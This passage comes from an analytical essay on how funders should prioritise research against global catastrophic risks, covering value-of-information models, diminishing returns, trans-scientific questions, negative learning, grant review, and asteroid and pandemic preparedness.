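Potency is by far the most uncertain of the three, and perfect information about it would be worth nearly as much as perfect information about the whole risk (6.8). But potency is also the hardest to measure, so among realistic studies, those of the concentration are worth the most and those of potency about a hundredth as much.

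That ranking depends on the measurement errors, which Hammitt and Shlyakhter chose for illustration. For potency, they assumed a typical error of a factor of ten billion, which would make the experiment almost useless. Their formula implies that a potency study would have been the best of the three unless its typical error exceeded a factor of about 10,000. A large gap in knowledge is a poor target for research only when the available methods are very bad, because even a crude measurement of a poorly known quantity can be worth more than a precise measurement of one that is already fairly well known.

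How promising the solvent looks compared with its substitute matters just as much. If the substitute were a hundred times safer, the value of perfect information about the solvent's risk would fall from 6.8 to 0.027 per million, because research would almost never justify lifting the ban.

Nordhaus and Popp (1997), in *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, used a probabilistic model of the economics of global warming to estimate the value of resolving its uncertainties sooner. They estimated $1 billion to $2 billion for each year sooner. (Their 1996 working paper gave $1.5–2 billion.) Two unknowns, the damage from climate change and the cost of cutting emissions, accounted for 75% of the value. All the others, including uncertainties about how the climate system works, accounted for the rest. This makes sense because deciding how far to cut emissions requires comparing damage with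 cost. The dollar figures are nearly 30 years old and depend on the model, but the method gives a climate research agency a reason to fund some questions before others, which a list of open questions can't provide.

### Overconfidence

All these calculations start from someone's estimate of their own uncertainty, which people tend to underestimate. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite studies in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but 20% to 45% of the true values fell outside. Physicists have done little better with fundamental constants such as the speed of light. About 2% of new measurements should have fallen far outside the error bars of the old ones, but 10% to 40% did.

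If an analyst's range is too narrow, results that would change the decision will look less likely than they are, or even impossible. An analyst who was sure that the measures against B could cut the risk by no more than 3 units would conclude that research on B was worthless. If the true maximum was 20, the analyst would have missed all of the research's value.

Hammitt and Shlyakhter measured the size of this effect with 382 forecasts of American energy demand in 1990, which the Department of Energy had published in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Each forecast had a low and a high figure. The researchers assumed that the true value had a 68% chance of falling between the two, and that the loss from an error grows with the square of its size. On those assumptions, perfect information would have been worth 668 times what an analyst would have calculated from the published ranges and a normal (bell-shaped)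 distribution.

Much of that factor came from 67 forecasts, more than one in six, whose errors were over ten times the stated margin. Without them, the factor falls from 668 to about 15. Squaring the errors also gives large misses heavy weight, so the effect would be smaller for a funder whose losses grew more slowly with the size of the error. Still, an analyst cannot know in advance which forecasts will be badly wrong. Hammitt and Shlyakhter recommend using distributions with longer tails, fitted to past errors in the same field. That would have cut the underestimate from 668-fold to about 50-fold.

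Overconfidence lowers the calculated value of research when payoffs rise or fall in proportion to the unknown quantity, which is common in risk analysis, but in other cases it can raise it. In an example from Hammitt and Shlyakhter, one option always pays zero and the other pays 1 − *x*², so the second is better only if *x* is between −1 and 1. If *x* could lie anywhere between −2 and 2, perfect information is worth 0.33. If the true range is −4 to 4, it is worth 0.17, because *x* is less likely to fall where the second option is better. An analyst who gave the narrower range would therefore overstate the value of research twofold. The same could happen with a remedy that works only under special conditions, because the more ways there are for the conditions to be wrong, the less likely a study is to find that the remedy is worth using.

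### Asteroids, dark comets and nuclear war

Barrett applied value-of-information analysis directly to global catastrophic risks. The usual method needs a dollar value for the harm, but published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. He avoided this problem by comparing measures only by how much each dollar spent on them reduces the annual probability of catastrophe.

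Call the cost of the best measure before research *C*₁ and the reduction in probability that it achieves *R*₁. After research, the best measure may be a different one, with cost *C*₂ and reduction *R*₂. Let *W* be the most that the funder should pay for the research. At that price, the funder gets the same reduction per dollar with the research as without it:

*R*₁ / *C*₁ = *R*₂ / (*C*₂ + *W*)

*W* = *C*₁ × (*R*₂ / *R*₁) − *C*₂

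Barrett's value of perfect information is the average of *W* over everything the research might reveal. For risks A and B, where both measures cost one budget, *W* is 5.6/4 − 1, or 0.4 budgets. This agrees with the earlier answer, since 0.4 is 29% of a total of 1.4.

The formula depends on some strong assumptions:

- Every global catastrophe is equally bad, and anything below the threshold doesn't count.
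- The risks are independent of one another unless the model links them.
- The annual probabilities stay constant over time.
- The costs of the measures are uncorrelated with the probabilities of catastrophe.
- The funder chooses whatever gives the greatest reduction per dollar, and has enough money to pay for it.

The first assumption removes the need for a dollar value. Baum and Barrett (2018) explain in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* that the severity of a catastrophe appears on both sides of every comparison and cancels out. They acknowledge that real catastrophes differ in severity and that the cancellation is doubtful if the severity is infinite. They add that a funder with a limited budget faces a "knapsack problem", which is to find the best set of measures it can afford.

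Barrett illustrated the method with ordinary asteroids, damocloids and nuclear war. Telescopes can spot ordinary asteroids long before an impact, but damocloids, which are dark and are probably extinct comets, may stay invisible until they are already heading for Earth. The averages in the last column are calculated from his ranges.

| Risk | Assumed annual probability of catastrophe | Average |
|---|---|---|
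| Undiscovered visible asteroids | 15% of one impact per 300,000 years, times an uncertainty factor of 0.5 to 2 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Dark comets | Zero to four impacts per 300,000 years, times the same factor | 1 in 130,000 |
| Nuclear war | Zero to 1 in 1,000, most likely 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,700 |

He compared an asteroid defence programme with a food stockpile. The programme would track and redirect asteroids at a cost of $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion in total. It would remove between 10% and 90% of the risk from visible asteroids but none of the risk from dark comets or nuclear war. Stockpiling a year's food for seven billion people would cost $1.8 trillion, at the $0.70 a day that the world's poorest people spend on food. It would remove between 10% and 90% of the risk from each of the three, because all three would kill people largely by ruining harvests.

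Barrett ran 10,000 simulations, drawing a value from each range every time, once with nuclear war in the model and once without.

| | Nuclear war included | Nuclear war excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Average reduction in probability per dollar: tracking and redirection | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Average reduction in probability per dollar: food stockpile | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Chance that the stockpile is the better measure | 0.8 | 0.001 |
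| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

With nuclear war included, the stockpile reduces risk about two and a half times as much per dollar as tracking does. When nuclear war is left out, tracking reduces risk about 20 times as much per dollar as the stockpile. On Barrett's averages, nuclear war accounts for about 98% of the risk that the stockpile reduces, so an analyst who leaves it out counts the stockpile's full cost but only about 2% of its benefit. A space agency responsible only for impacts would reject the stockpile, while a government responsible for all three risks might prefer it. An agency that assesses its own risk in isolation will undervalue any measure that also protects against other risks.

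Research on one risk can therefore also be worth paying for because it could change a decision about another. If the other inputs stay at their averages, the two measures tie when the annual probability of nuclear catastrophe is about 1.3 in 10,000. Barrett's most likely value, 1 in 10,000, is below that point, and his average, nearly 4 in 10,000, is above it. If a study convinced the funder that the probability was 1 in 10,000, the funder would move its money from food to telescopes.

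Barrett calls the model "notional", and its results shouldn't be quoted as estimates of what research is worth. He based the range for nuclear war loosely on a few published estimates and treated every nuclear war as a global catastrophe. He left out the stockpile's possible benefits in a pandemic and newer asteroid surveys, which have often lowered estimates of the risk.

The $400 million estimate needs particular care because the value of information depends partly on how much the funder could spend afterwards, which Barrett's assumption of an adequate budget obscures. The estimate comes from a case where research has a 0.001 chance of changing the choice, or about ten of the 10,000 simulations. It seems to be so large because the stockpile is expensive. In those few simulations, the funder goes on to spend $1.8 trillion on food. One-thousandth of that is $1.8 billion, so even a modest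 gain in efficiency in those cases produces an average value of several hundred million dollars. The same research would be worth almost nothing to a space agency that could never buy the stockpile.

He also suggests that research can have some value even when it probably won't change which measure is best. On Raiffa and Schlaifer's definition, that is true only if the result could change something else, such as how much the funder spends.

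With Raiffa and Schlaifer's method, free information never has a negative expected value, because the decision-maker can ignore it. Other decision rules don't always have this property. Khabbazan, in *Cost-Risk Analysis Reconsidered*, points out that climate information can have a negative expected value when governments aim to reach an uncertain temperature target at the lowest cost. A negative value is a sign of a flaw in the rule, not a reason to avoid learning.

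Barrett advises starting a real assessment broad and shallow, with every major risk and a rough range for each number. The analyst then calculates which ranges would be most valuable to narrow, and commissions research on them. A funder can do the first round in a spreadsheet. That round would include poorly understood risks in the comparison from the beginning, whereas an analyst who waited for good data would have left them out.

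### Research that creates a remedy

The research considered so far only helps a funder choose among measures that already exist. Raiffa and Schlaifer say that any analysis begins with an intuitive selection of the options that seem worth considering, and the calculation then compares those. It can't include a remedy that nobody has invented. The expected value of perfect information is therefore an upper limit on the value of research that informs a choice among existing options, but research that creates a new option can be worth more.

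In the example of A and B, suppose a laboratory has a 10% chance of developing a new measure against B that would cut the risk by 30 units for the same budget. If it fails, the funder still has A. The average result is

0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6,

a gain of 2.6 units, compared with 1.6 for perfect information about the existing measures.

Barrett's model has a gap of this kind. He assumed that redirection cannot help against dark comets, at least without further investment in finding them, possibly with infrared or radar. If such research succeeded and redirection worked as well on comets as on asteroids, which is optimistic because comets may give less warning, the tracking programme would cover about 14 times as much risk as before, on his averages. It would overtake the food stockpile even with nuclear war included, and by his formula a funder could pay up to about $33 billion for the research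 and the new instruments. At a one-in-ten chance of success, the figure would still be about $3 billion, more than the $2 billion for perfect information about everything in the model. Barrett also left out alternative foods that people could produce after a crop failure, which researchers could also develop. He thought these might be more cost-effective than a stockpile, though more uncertain.

This matters most for risks in the bottom-right corner of the earlier grid, where people understand neither the risk nor the remedies. The main reason to research these risks is to find a measure that works. A funder who calculated only the value of choosing among existing measures would see little difference between them and might conclude that research was pointless.

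The argument that a project might lead to a remedy is easy to abuse, since anyone can make it about their own work. Estimating the project's value requires a probability of success and an estimate of how much better the new measure would be than the best existing one. For a poorly understood risk, there may be few past attempts to base either on. Some projects can both produce new measures and inform existing spending, because a failed attempt at a remedy can show that a whole approach is hopeless. A reviewer can still ask separately which results would redirect existing spending and what new measures worth funding the project might produce.

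## Allowing for diminishing returns and for questions research cannot settle

The chance that research will produce a remedy is hardest to estimate when nobody has come close to finding one. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) offers a rough model for problems whose difficulty people cannot guess to within a factor of ten. A funder can use it to work out when a neglected problem is a better use of money than a popular one, and how long it will remain so.

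### Problems of unknown difficulty

The model assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, which is the total spending needed to solve it, and that spending less solves none of it. Real research is more gradual, but the simplification lets a funder who doesn't know the difficulty assign probabilities to a range of possible totals.

Cotton-Barratt uses a log-uniform prior for the total spending needed to reach a solution, which means that every doubling of spending has the same chance of reaching it. Going from $10 million to $20 million is as likely to succeed as going from $500 million to $1 billion, which costs 50 times as much.

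Suppose researchers have spent *z* without success, and the chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches *y* is *p*. The chance of a solution by some total *w* in between is

*p* × ln(*w*/*z*) / ln(*y*/*z*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of that curve at *z* is the chance of success per extra dollar:

*p* / (*z* × ln(*y*/*z*)).

The remaining probability, 1 − *p*, covers the cases where the problem is harder than *y* or impossible.

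Take two fields whose solutions would be equally valuable. Field A is large and promising, while field B is small and probably hopeless.

| | Field A | Field B now | Field B later, still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent so far (*z*) | $1 billion | $10 million | $100 million |
| Later total (*y*) | $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Chance of a solution by then (*p*) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.026 |
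| Chance of success from a further $1 million | 0.022% | 0.109% | 0.011% |

A further $1 million is about five times as likely to bring success in B as in A. A is 20 times as tractable, counting *p* and the logarithm together, but researchers have already spent 100 times as much on it.

The advantage doesn't last. Raising B's total from $10 million to $100 million covers half of its range on the logarithmic scale, so that spending has a 2.5% chance of success. If it fails, the remaining chance is 2.5% out of 97.5%, which gives the new *p* of 0.026. B's total is also ten times larger by then, so its figure falls to half of A's.

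Further funding is equally valuable in the two fields once B's total reaches about $51 million. The $41 million needed to reach that point has a 1.8% chance of success if spent on B and a 0.9% chance if spent on A. On these numbers, a funder should support a limited programme in B and then move to A, unless that programme has changed their view of *p*.

### How far to trust the formula

The estimate of *y* has little effect on the result. If B's upper total were $100 billion instead of $1 billion, with the same *p*, the chance of success from a further $1 million would only halve. Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability may matter less than a problem's scale or neglectedness, because with the logarithm, errors about the difficulty are unlikely to change the answer by more than a factor of about ten.

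But that reassurance doesn't extend to *p*, which is usually what people disagree about for poorly understood risks. B loses its lead over A if *p* is below 0.01 instead of 0.05, and few people could defend one figure over the other for a problem that nobody knows how to approach. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a very small *p* rules out a problem such as building a perpetual motion machine, and that the prior fails for travel to other stars, which might be possible but certainly won't be cheap. The formula favours neglected problems only if there is a real chance that they are easy.

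His rough test for using the prior is that no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30% chance of containing the answer. Field A exceeds that limit, with a 50% chance in a single tenfold range. The test applies to beliefs held before work begins, though, and spending $1 billion without success could have concentrated them. Even so, anyone that confident about A probably knows something about how hard the problem is, and should use that knowledge directly.

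The log-uniform prior also fits badly when part of the work has a predictable cost. If every possible remedy needs a $500 million trial, the first $10 million can't solve the problem, however neglected it is. The Pareto distribution, a scale-free alternative, gives a chance of success per dollar of *α*/*z*, where *z* is past spending and *α* is a constant to estimate from other problems. The chance is again inversely proportional to past spending, so that result doesn't depend on the log-uniform prior alone.

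Somebody else might have solved the problem later, in which case extra funding only brings the solution forward. Each extra dollar brings it forward by 1/*R* years, where *R* is the field's annual spending in dollars in the year when the solution would have arrived. If *R* is $5 million, an extra $1 million brings the solution forward by 73 days. If other funders have raised *R* to $100 million by then, the same amount brings it forward by less than four days. For a catastrophe with an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 and a remedy that eliminates the risk, these gains lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 100,000 respectively. A funder should therefore give less weight to a neglected problem that is about to become popular.

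This changes when a remedy has to be ready before a particular technology comes into use. An extra week could then decide whether the remedy is ready in time, or it could make no difference, so the chance of success by the deadline is a better guide.

Cotton-Barratt's simplest formula for a field with other funders multiplies *p* by the annual benefit of a solution, then divides by annual spending times ln(*y*/*z*). Here *p* is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from *z* to *y*. For nuclear fusion, he guessed a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. That gives $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. The formula assumes that other funders don't react, though they might follow a promising start or leave a field that seems to have enough money.

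The evidence for diminishing returns is better for whole fields, which contain many problems. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries had accumulated at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, which implies logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, found the same pattern in American drug approvals, though he noted that the reasons are unclear. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the late 2010s as it had in the early 1970s.

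Returns may diminish more slowly in young fields. A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, cited by Cotton-Barratt, found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of all contributors in a new field, but only logarithmically in mature fields. Under a square-root rule, a tenfold increase in spending cuts the return on the next dollar to about a third instead of a tenth. If B's return fell that slowly, it would still be 0.034% at $100 million, and B would still be ahead of A. Counting first-rate contributors is a doubtful way to measure progress, so the study makes it less certain when B's lead ends but gives little reason to assume that it lasts.

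### Where papers and money go now

To apply any of this, a funder has to know how much effort each risk already receives. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched a large open catalogue of research in July 2024 for documents that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They found 3,437, removed those that were unconnected or irrelevant, and reviewed the remaining 1,105, which they grouped by shared references.

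The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. It forms ten clusters, of which AI is the largest and climate change a close second. Pandemics, emerging biotechnologies and the resilience of food supplies each have a cluster. The others cover general matters such as governance and the foundations of the field. None is devoted to nuclear war, asteroids or volcanoes.

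The search was for a particular vocabulary, and Jehn and colleagues point out that the research relevant to these risks is much larger. An astronomer can track asteroids for a whole career without writing "existential risk", while people who study AI catastrophes use the phrase all the time. The count is therefore a fair guide to what the specialist field discusses but a poor guide to how much anybody knows about a risk, so it does not by itself show that a funder should move money from AI to nuclear war.

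The number of papers in a cluster can mislead a funder about how neglected a specific question is. Only two documents in the climate cluster explored what an existential risk from climate change would be, and most of those in the pandemics cluster used "existential risk" as a general description of danger.

There seems to be no equally systematic count of money or staff. Counting them is difficult in large part because the fields have unclear boundaries. Biosecurity overlaps with ordinary public health, work on nuclear risk with defence and diplomacy, and planetary defence with astronomy, so any total depends heavily on what the person counting includes.

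*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites an estimate by Growiec and Prettner that about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while billions went to making AI more capable. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety and security in 2026. The figures don't measure quite the same thing, since "safety and security" may be broader and grants can run for several years. If they are roughly comparable, spending on reducing AI risk has grown at least twentyfold in six years.

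In Cotton-Barratt's simplest version, a twentyfold rise in annual spending cuts the value of the next dollar to a twentieth of what it was, if nothing else changes. Other things may well have changed. For example, a funder could now think that the danger is greater or that a remedy is more likely to be found. But the argument from neglect was much stronger in 2020 than it is now, and anyone who still relies on it for AI as a whole should say which part of the field remains neglected.

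### When a field can't use the money

The formula assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of research however quickly the money arrives. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that labour is less flexible than money. A field with ten good researchers can't grow to a hundred in a year. Studies of research spending in general have also found that returns fall quite sharply as more people work in parallel, partly because they duplicate one another's work.

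Jehn and colleagues found signs of this limit. A small group of authors wrote most of the documents on food resilience and on the foundations of the field, and many of the most prolific authors worked at a few institutes, one of which has since closed. In 2020 the number of documents on pandemics rose while every other cluster stayed level or shrank. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had switched to pandemics from other risks. If so, part of the extra work on pandemics replaced work on those risks.

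Suppose that field B spends $2 million a year and can double its spending annually without lowering its standards. It would spend $4 million next year, then $8 million, $16 million and $32 million, so the extra $41 million that brings it level with A would last into the fourth year. A funder who spent it all in the first year would get less than the calculated 1.8% chance of success. Fellowships and training might be a better use of early money, though they delay the research.

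### Questions that science can't answer

More money and more people do not help if the question has no scientific answer. In *Science and trans-science* (1972), the American nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can state in the language of science but science cannot answer.

His main example concerns low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. The yearly limit that regulators then accepted for the public was close to 150 millirems. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by half a percent. To detect that increase directly with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 8 billion mice. Even with 60% confidence, they would need 195 million.

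Very rare accidents present a similar difficulty. Engineers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure by combining the failure rates of components, and might arrive at 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. Checking that figure by observation would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to see an average of one accident. The engineers also cannot prove that they have listed every way a reactor could fail. Most estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe have both weaknesses.

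Weinberg thought human behaviour was beyond science for a different reason. Social scientists can sometimes predict what large groups will do on average, but President Kennedy had to judge what one man, Khrushchev, would do in the Cuban missile crisis. The likelihood of nuclear war depends on individual leaders' decisions like these.

His last category is values, which includes setting priorities within science. The comparison of A and B relied on such a judgement, namely that their solutions are equally valuable.

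A reply to Weinberg in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with those it can't answer yet. Funders need that distinction because money can help overcome limits that come from present methods. Weinberg himself mentioned indirect experiments, comparing X-rays with other kinds of radiation, which suggested that the effect of X-rays at low doses grows with the square of the dose. He called them suggestive, not definitive, but they needed far fewer than 8 billion mice. If they were right, the danger at low doses was much smaller than it would be if the effect grew in proportion to the dose.

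A proposal to study a seemingly unanswerable question is worth reconsidering if it approaches the question indirectly. A proposal to estimate the probability of nuclear war from another round of expert opinion is harder to justify, since more opinions won't show what a future leader will decide. The same money could fund work on a related question that research can answer, such as how much soot a burning city produces.

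Weinberg wanted scientists to answer the parts of a question that research can settle, then leave the rest to adversarial hearings, in which opposing experts are cross-examined before somebody who has to decide. He discussed the objection that members of the public are less well informed at such hearings than the companies they oppose. Foundations would face a similar imbalance in assessing a poorly understood risk if one side had all the paid researchers.

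### When research misleads

Research can also produce new technical information that moves scientific opinion away from what later turns out to be the right answer. Climate researchers call this "negative learning." In the early 1980s, as chemists refined their models, they projected less and less damage to the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica that the models had not predicted. Researchers have identified other possible cases in work on the West Antarctic ice sheet and in projections of population and energy use.

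The rule that free information never has a negative expected value assumes that the decision-maker knows how reliable the information is. Negative learning happens when they don't, so it is consistent with the rule.

In the earlier example, the measures had a 10% chance of working, and a study should give a positive result 80% of the time if they work and 10% of the time if they fail. Suppose the measures do work, but every such study has a blind spot and gives a positive result only 10% of the time whether or not they work. Three studies in a row will all be negative 73% of the time. A funder unaware of the blind spot would treat the three results as independent evidence and lower the chance that the measures work from 10% to 2.4%, then 0.5%, then 0.12%.

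The funder wasn't going to pay for those measures at 10% either, so the three flawed studies don't change the immediate decision. But they do damage later if somebody runs a sound study and gets a positive result. The chance would then rise only to about 1%, instead of 47% without the flawed studies, and the funder would probably dismiss the sound study as a fluke.

Research can lead to negative learning, though it usually does not. Forecasts of the world's population in 2000, for instance, were reasonably accurate from the late 1950s onwards. Negative learning is more likely where nobody can check a method against real events, as in most work on poorly understood catastrophes. A funder can reduce the danger by paying for studies that rest on different assumptions, even when one method looks best, and by asking each group what it would expect to see if its model were wrong.

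### Does grant review exclude unusual work?

That sort of variety may be hard to achieve through ordinary grant review. The philosopher Adrian Currie argues that science as now organised is badly suited to studying existential risks. He distinguishes "cold" searches, in which researchers work methodically through ideas close to what they already believe, from "hot" searches, in which they jump to distant ideas.

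*Existential Risk, Creativity and Well-Adapted Science* (Currie, 2024) argues that the incentives in science favour cold searches. Applicants depend on their peers' approval and usually have to state their goals in advance, which is awkward for exploratory work. They also risk their reputations by taking an odd idea seriously. Jobs are scarce too, and Currie cites a *Nature* editorial reporting that only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post. He argues that existential risks need hot searches because these risks are unprecedented, involve systems that interact unpredictably, and may include dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

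He calls the argument informal and his list of causes speculative, but the argument has some independent support. In *Risky Business*, an article from the physics research funder FQxI, the biologist Carl Bergstrom says that researchers blame agencies for refusing to fund risky work, while agencies blame researchers for not proposing it. Bergstrom and the statistician Kevin Gross analysed grant review in 2021 and concluded that both are partly right. Funders have to judge a project before anyone has done it, so applicants have good reason to propose something that reviewers already find plausible.

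The early history of AI safety funding also fits, since a panel of academic AI researchers in 2014 might well have rejected the subject. Currie's own paper had a grant from a private charity. But the literature on catastrophic risk has grown about fifteenfold since 2010 and now draws on economics, psychology, agriculture and climate modelling, so any obstacles reviewers create haven't stopped the field from growing or diversifying.

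Private money doesn't clearly solve the problem either. Currie lists centralised funding among the causes of conservatism, and funding is centralised in a field that depends on one or two large foundations. Researchers who once had to please a panel may instead have to please a few programme officers, whose opinions can be just as uniform.

A larger gap in the argument is that an unusual idea may be a bad one. Currie admits that his definition of creativity doesn't clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. A reviewer has good reason to reject any proposal, far-fetched or conventional, if no likely result would change anybody's decision. Some catastrophic risks also call for patient cold searching, such as the systematic sky surveys astronomers use to find the remaining asteroids.

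Currie points out that a community can explore widely even if every member is cautious, provided they start from different assumptions. A funder could therefore support several conventional teams from different disciplines without picking out a maverick. To test whether reviewers reject valuable work, a funder could award some grants by lottery among all proposals that meet a basic standard, and others by the usual scores. Some years later, assessors who don't know how each grant was chosen could compare the two groups' findings.

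## Deciding between research and measures already available

Research competes with mitigation for money. When people already know how to reduce a risk, another study is unlikely to change what anyone should do. They lack money and political will, so most of the budget for that risk should go to implementation. But this applies only to risks with a remedy that works at the scale of the catastrophe, and few have one. Even for asteroids, the usual example of a well-understood risk, part of the remaining work is research.

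### Asteroids

In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across, and reached that target around 2010. Survey telescopes photograph the same patch of sky several times, and software picks out the points that have moved. After repeated sightings, astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit decades ahead. If the orbit is safe, they can drop that asteroid from the estimate of the remaining risk.

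Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection* collected successive estimates of the risk from asteroid impacts. In 2003 NASA projected that, as of 2008, impacts would kill an average of about 150 people a year. The National Research Council's 2010 figure was 91, and a 2012 presentation gave 64, falling to 33 by 2030. These are long-run averages. In almost every year nobody dies, but a rare large impact could kill billions. Changes in the models may explain part of the fall in the estimates.

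If a survey found an asteroid on a collision course with Earth, someone would have to deflect it. In September 2022 NASA tested whether this was possible by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one. NASA had defined success as changing the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by at least 73 seconds. The impact shortened it by about 33 minutes, from 11 hours 55 minutes. Debris flying off the surface added to the push, making it probably two to five times what the spacecraft alone would have given. The European Space Agency's Hera probe is due to reach Dimorphos in late 2026 and measure its mass, which should narrow that range.

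DART showed that deflection can work on an asteroid of that size. No known method would deflect one big enough to cause human extinction, according to *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. But astronomers have found nearly all asteroids that large and none is heading for Earth, so there is little reason to spend heavily on developing a way to deflect them.

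The largest gap in the asteroid survey is among smaller asteroids. Congress told NASA in 2005 to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, and NASA has found fewer than half. In January 2022 its planetary defence office estimated that finishing would take more than 30 years at the current rate. Some of the missing asteroids are too dark for ordinary telescopes, and others approach from the direction of the Sun. NASA's *NEO Surveyor* describes an infrared space telescope that could find both kinds, including the dark ones, which glow in the infrared as sunlight warms them.

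Engineers knew how to build the NEO Surveyor telescope, but in spring 2022 NASA cut the project's funding by more than 30%. The National Space Society, which campaigns for space exploration, says this cut and a reduced budget request for the following year delayed the telescope by at least two years. It was being assembled and tested by May 2026. NASA plans to launch it no earlier than September 2027 and has committed to launching it by June 2028.

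The delay to NEO Surveyor is a good example of a shortage of money rather than knowledge, but an asteroid 140 metres across would devastate a region without ending civilisation. Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* sorts objects by diameter as an approximation of mass, which best predicts how destructive an impact would be. A funder concerned only with global catastrophe should sort objects by diameter too, and credit NEO Surveyor mainly for the few large objects and comets it might find.

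Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, produced the best-known estimate of what asteroid defence is worth. He supposed that a $20 billion system would halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by asteroid this century. If 10 billion people would otherwise live at any one time for another 1.6 million years, the system saves an average of

0.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 1.6 × 10¹⁶ = 8 billion life-years,

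which is $2.50 for each one. Nearly all of that value lies in the distant future. Counting only 10 billion people with 40 years left to live, the cost comes to about $100,000 per life-year.

RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports that Matheny also argued that ordinary valuations of life would justify spending $16–32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity had only a generation left. That is hard to reconcile with the 2010 estimate of 91 deaths a year. Preventing all of them for $16 billion a year would cost about $176 million per death, more than ten times what US agencies normally consider worth paying. A much smaller programme was enough to make progress. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* cites a 2010 estimate of $250 million a year, for somewhat under a decade, to monitor 90% of the objects over 140 metres and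 test a deflection.

### Pandemics

Some effective measures against pandemics, such as stockpiling masks, need hardly any further research. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the US Strategic National Stockpile distributed about 85 million N95 respirators, masks that filter fine particles, and the government largely failed to replace them. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the stockpile held about 12 million respirators and 30 million surgical masks, together about 1% of the 3.5 billion that officials thought a severe pandemic might require.

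The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that adequate pandemic preparation worldwide would cost about $31 billion a year, including $10.5 billion in additional international funding. Most of the money would go on familiar measures such as disease surveillance, laboratories and trained staff. The Pandemic Fund, set up that year to help fill the funding gap, began with about $1.4 billion in total.

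Other measures do need research. A vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses would be extremely useful, but none exists for most families. Lamps that emit far-ultraviolet light might disinfect the air in occupied rooms, but researchers still have to establish how much infection they prevent in ordinary buildings and whether years of exposure are safe. Installing lamps in every school before trials answer these questions would be a mistake, but so would waiting for those trials to finish before buying respirators.

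A funder should therefore allocate its budget measure by measure instead of labelling the whole risk "understood" or "not understood". The best use of the money also depends on the funder's size. A government can buy a billion respirators, but a foundation with $10 million could cover only about a thousandth of the annual gap in international funding. The foundation might achieve more by paying for a trial whose result would guide a government's purchases.

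### When to wait and when to act

Waiting to learn more is most valuable when a mistake would be permanent. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop an area of land or preserve it. Development is irreversible, but a government that preserves the land can still develop it later.

Suppose development is equally likely to turn out 10 units better than preservation or 6 units worse. The average is a gain of 2, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours development. But if the government will learn next year which case is true, it can wait and develop only in the good case, for an average gain of 5. Even if the delay reduces the gain by 1 unit, waiting is worth 4 and is the better choice. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open its option value. It exists even if the government has no dislike of risk,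 as long as the government learns something by waiting. If it will know no more next year than it does now, waiting only loses 1 unit.

Irreversibility can be a reason to wait for research, because money spent on a useless remedy can't be recovered, or a reason to act now, because a catastrophe that happens during the research can't be undone. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year for 30 years. An existing measure would halve that risk, and research might produce one that cuts it by 60%. The table adds up the annual probabilities, which slightly overstates the total risk.

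| Policy | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use the existing measure, no research | 30 × 0.5% | 15% |
| Wait three years for the better measure | (3 × 1%) + (27 × 0.4%) | 13.8% |
| Wait six years for the better measure | (6 × 1%) + (24 × 0.4%) | 15.6% |
| Use the existing measure, switch after three years | (3 × 0.5%) + (27 × 0.4%) | 12.3% |

Waiting for the research is better than using the existing measure now only if the research takes less than five years. Using the existing measure now and switching later is better still, if the funder can afford both and the first measure doesn't rule out the second. A funder who presents research and action as alternatives should explain which of those two conditions isn't met.

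The amount of warning also matters. Astronomers would probably discover a large asteroid decades before an impact, so a government can postpone most spending on deflection until they find one that is going to hit Earth. A pandemic can spread worldwide within weeks, so governments have to stockpile respirators in advance.

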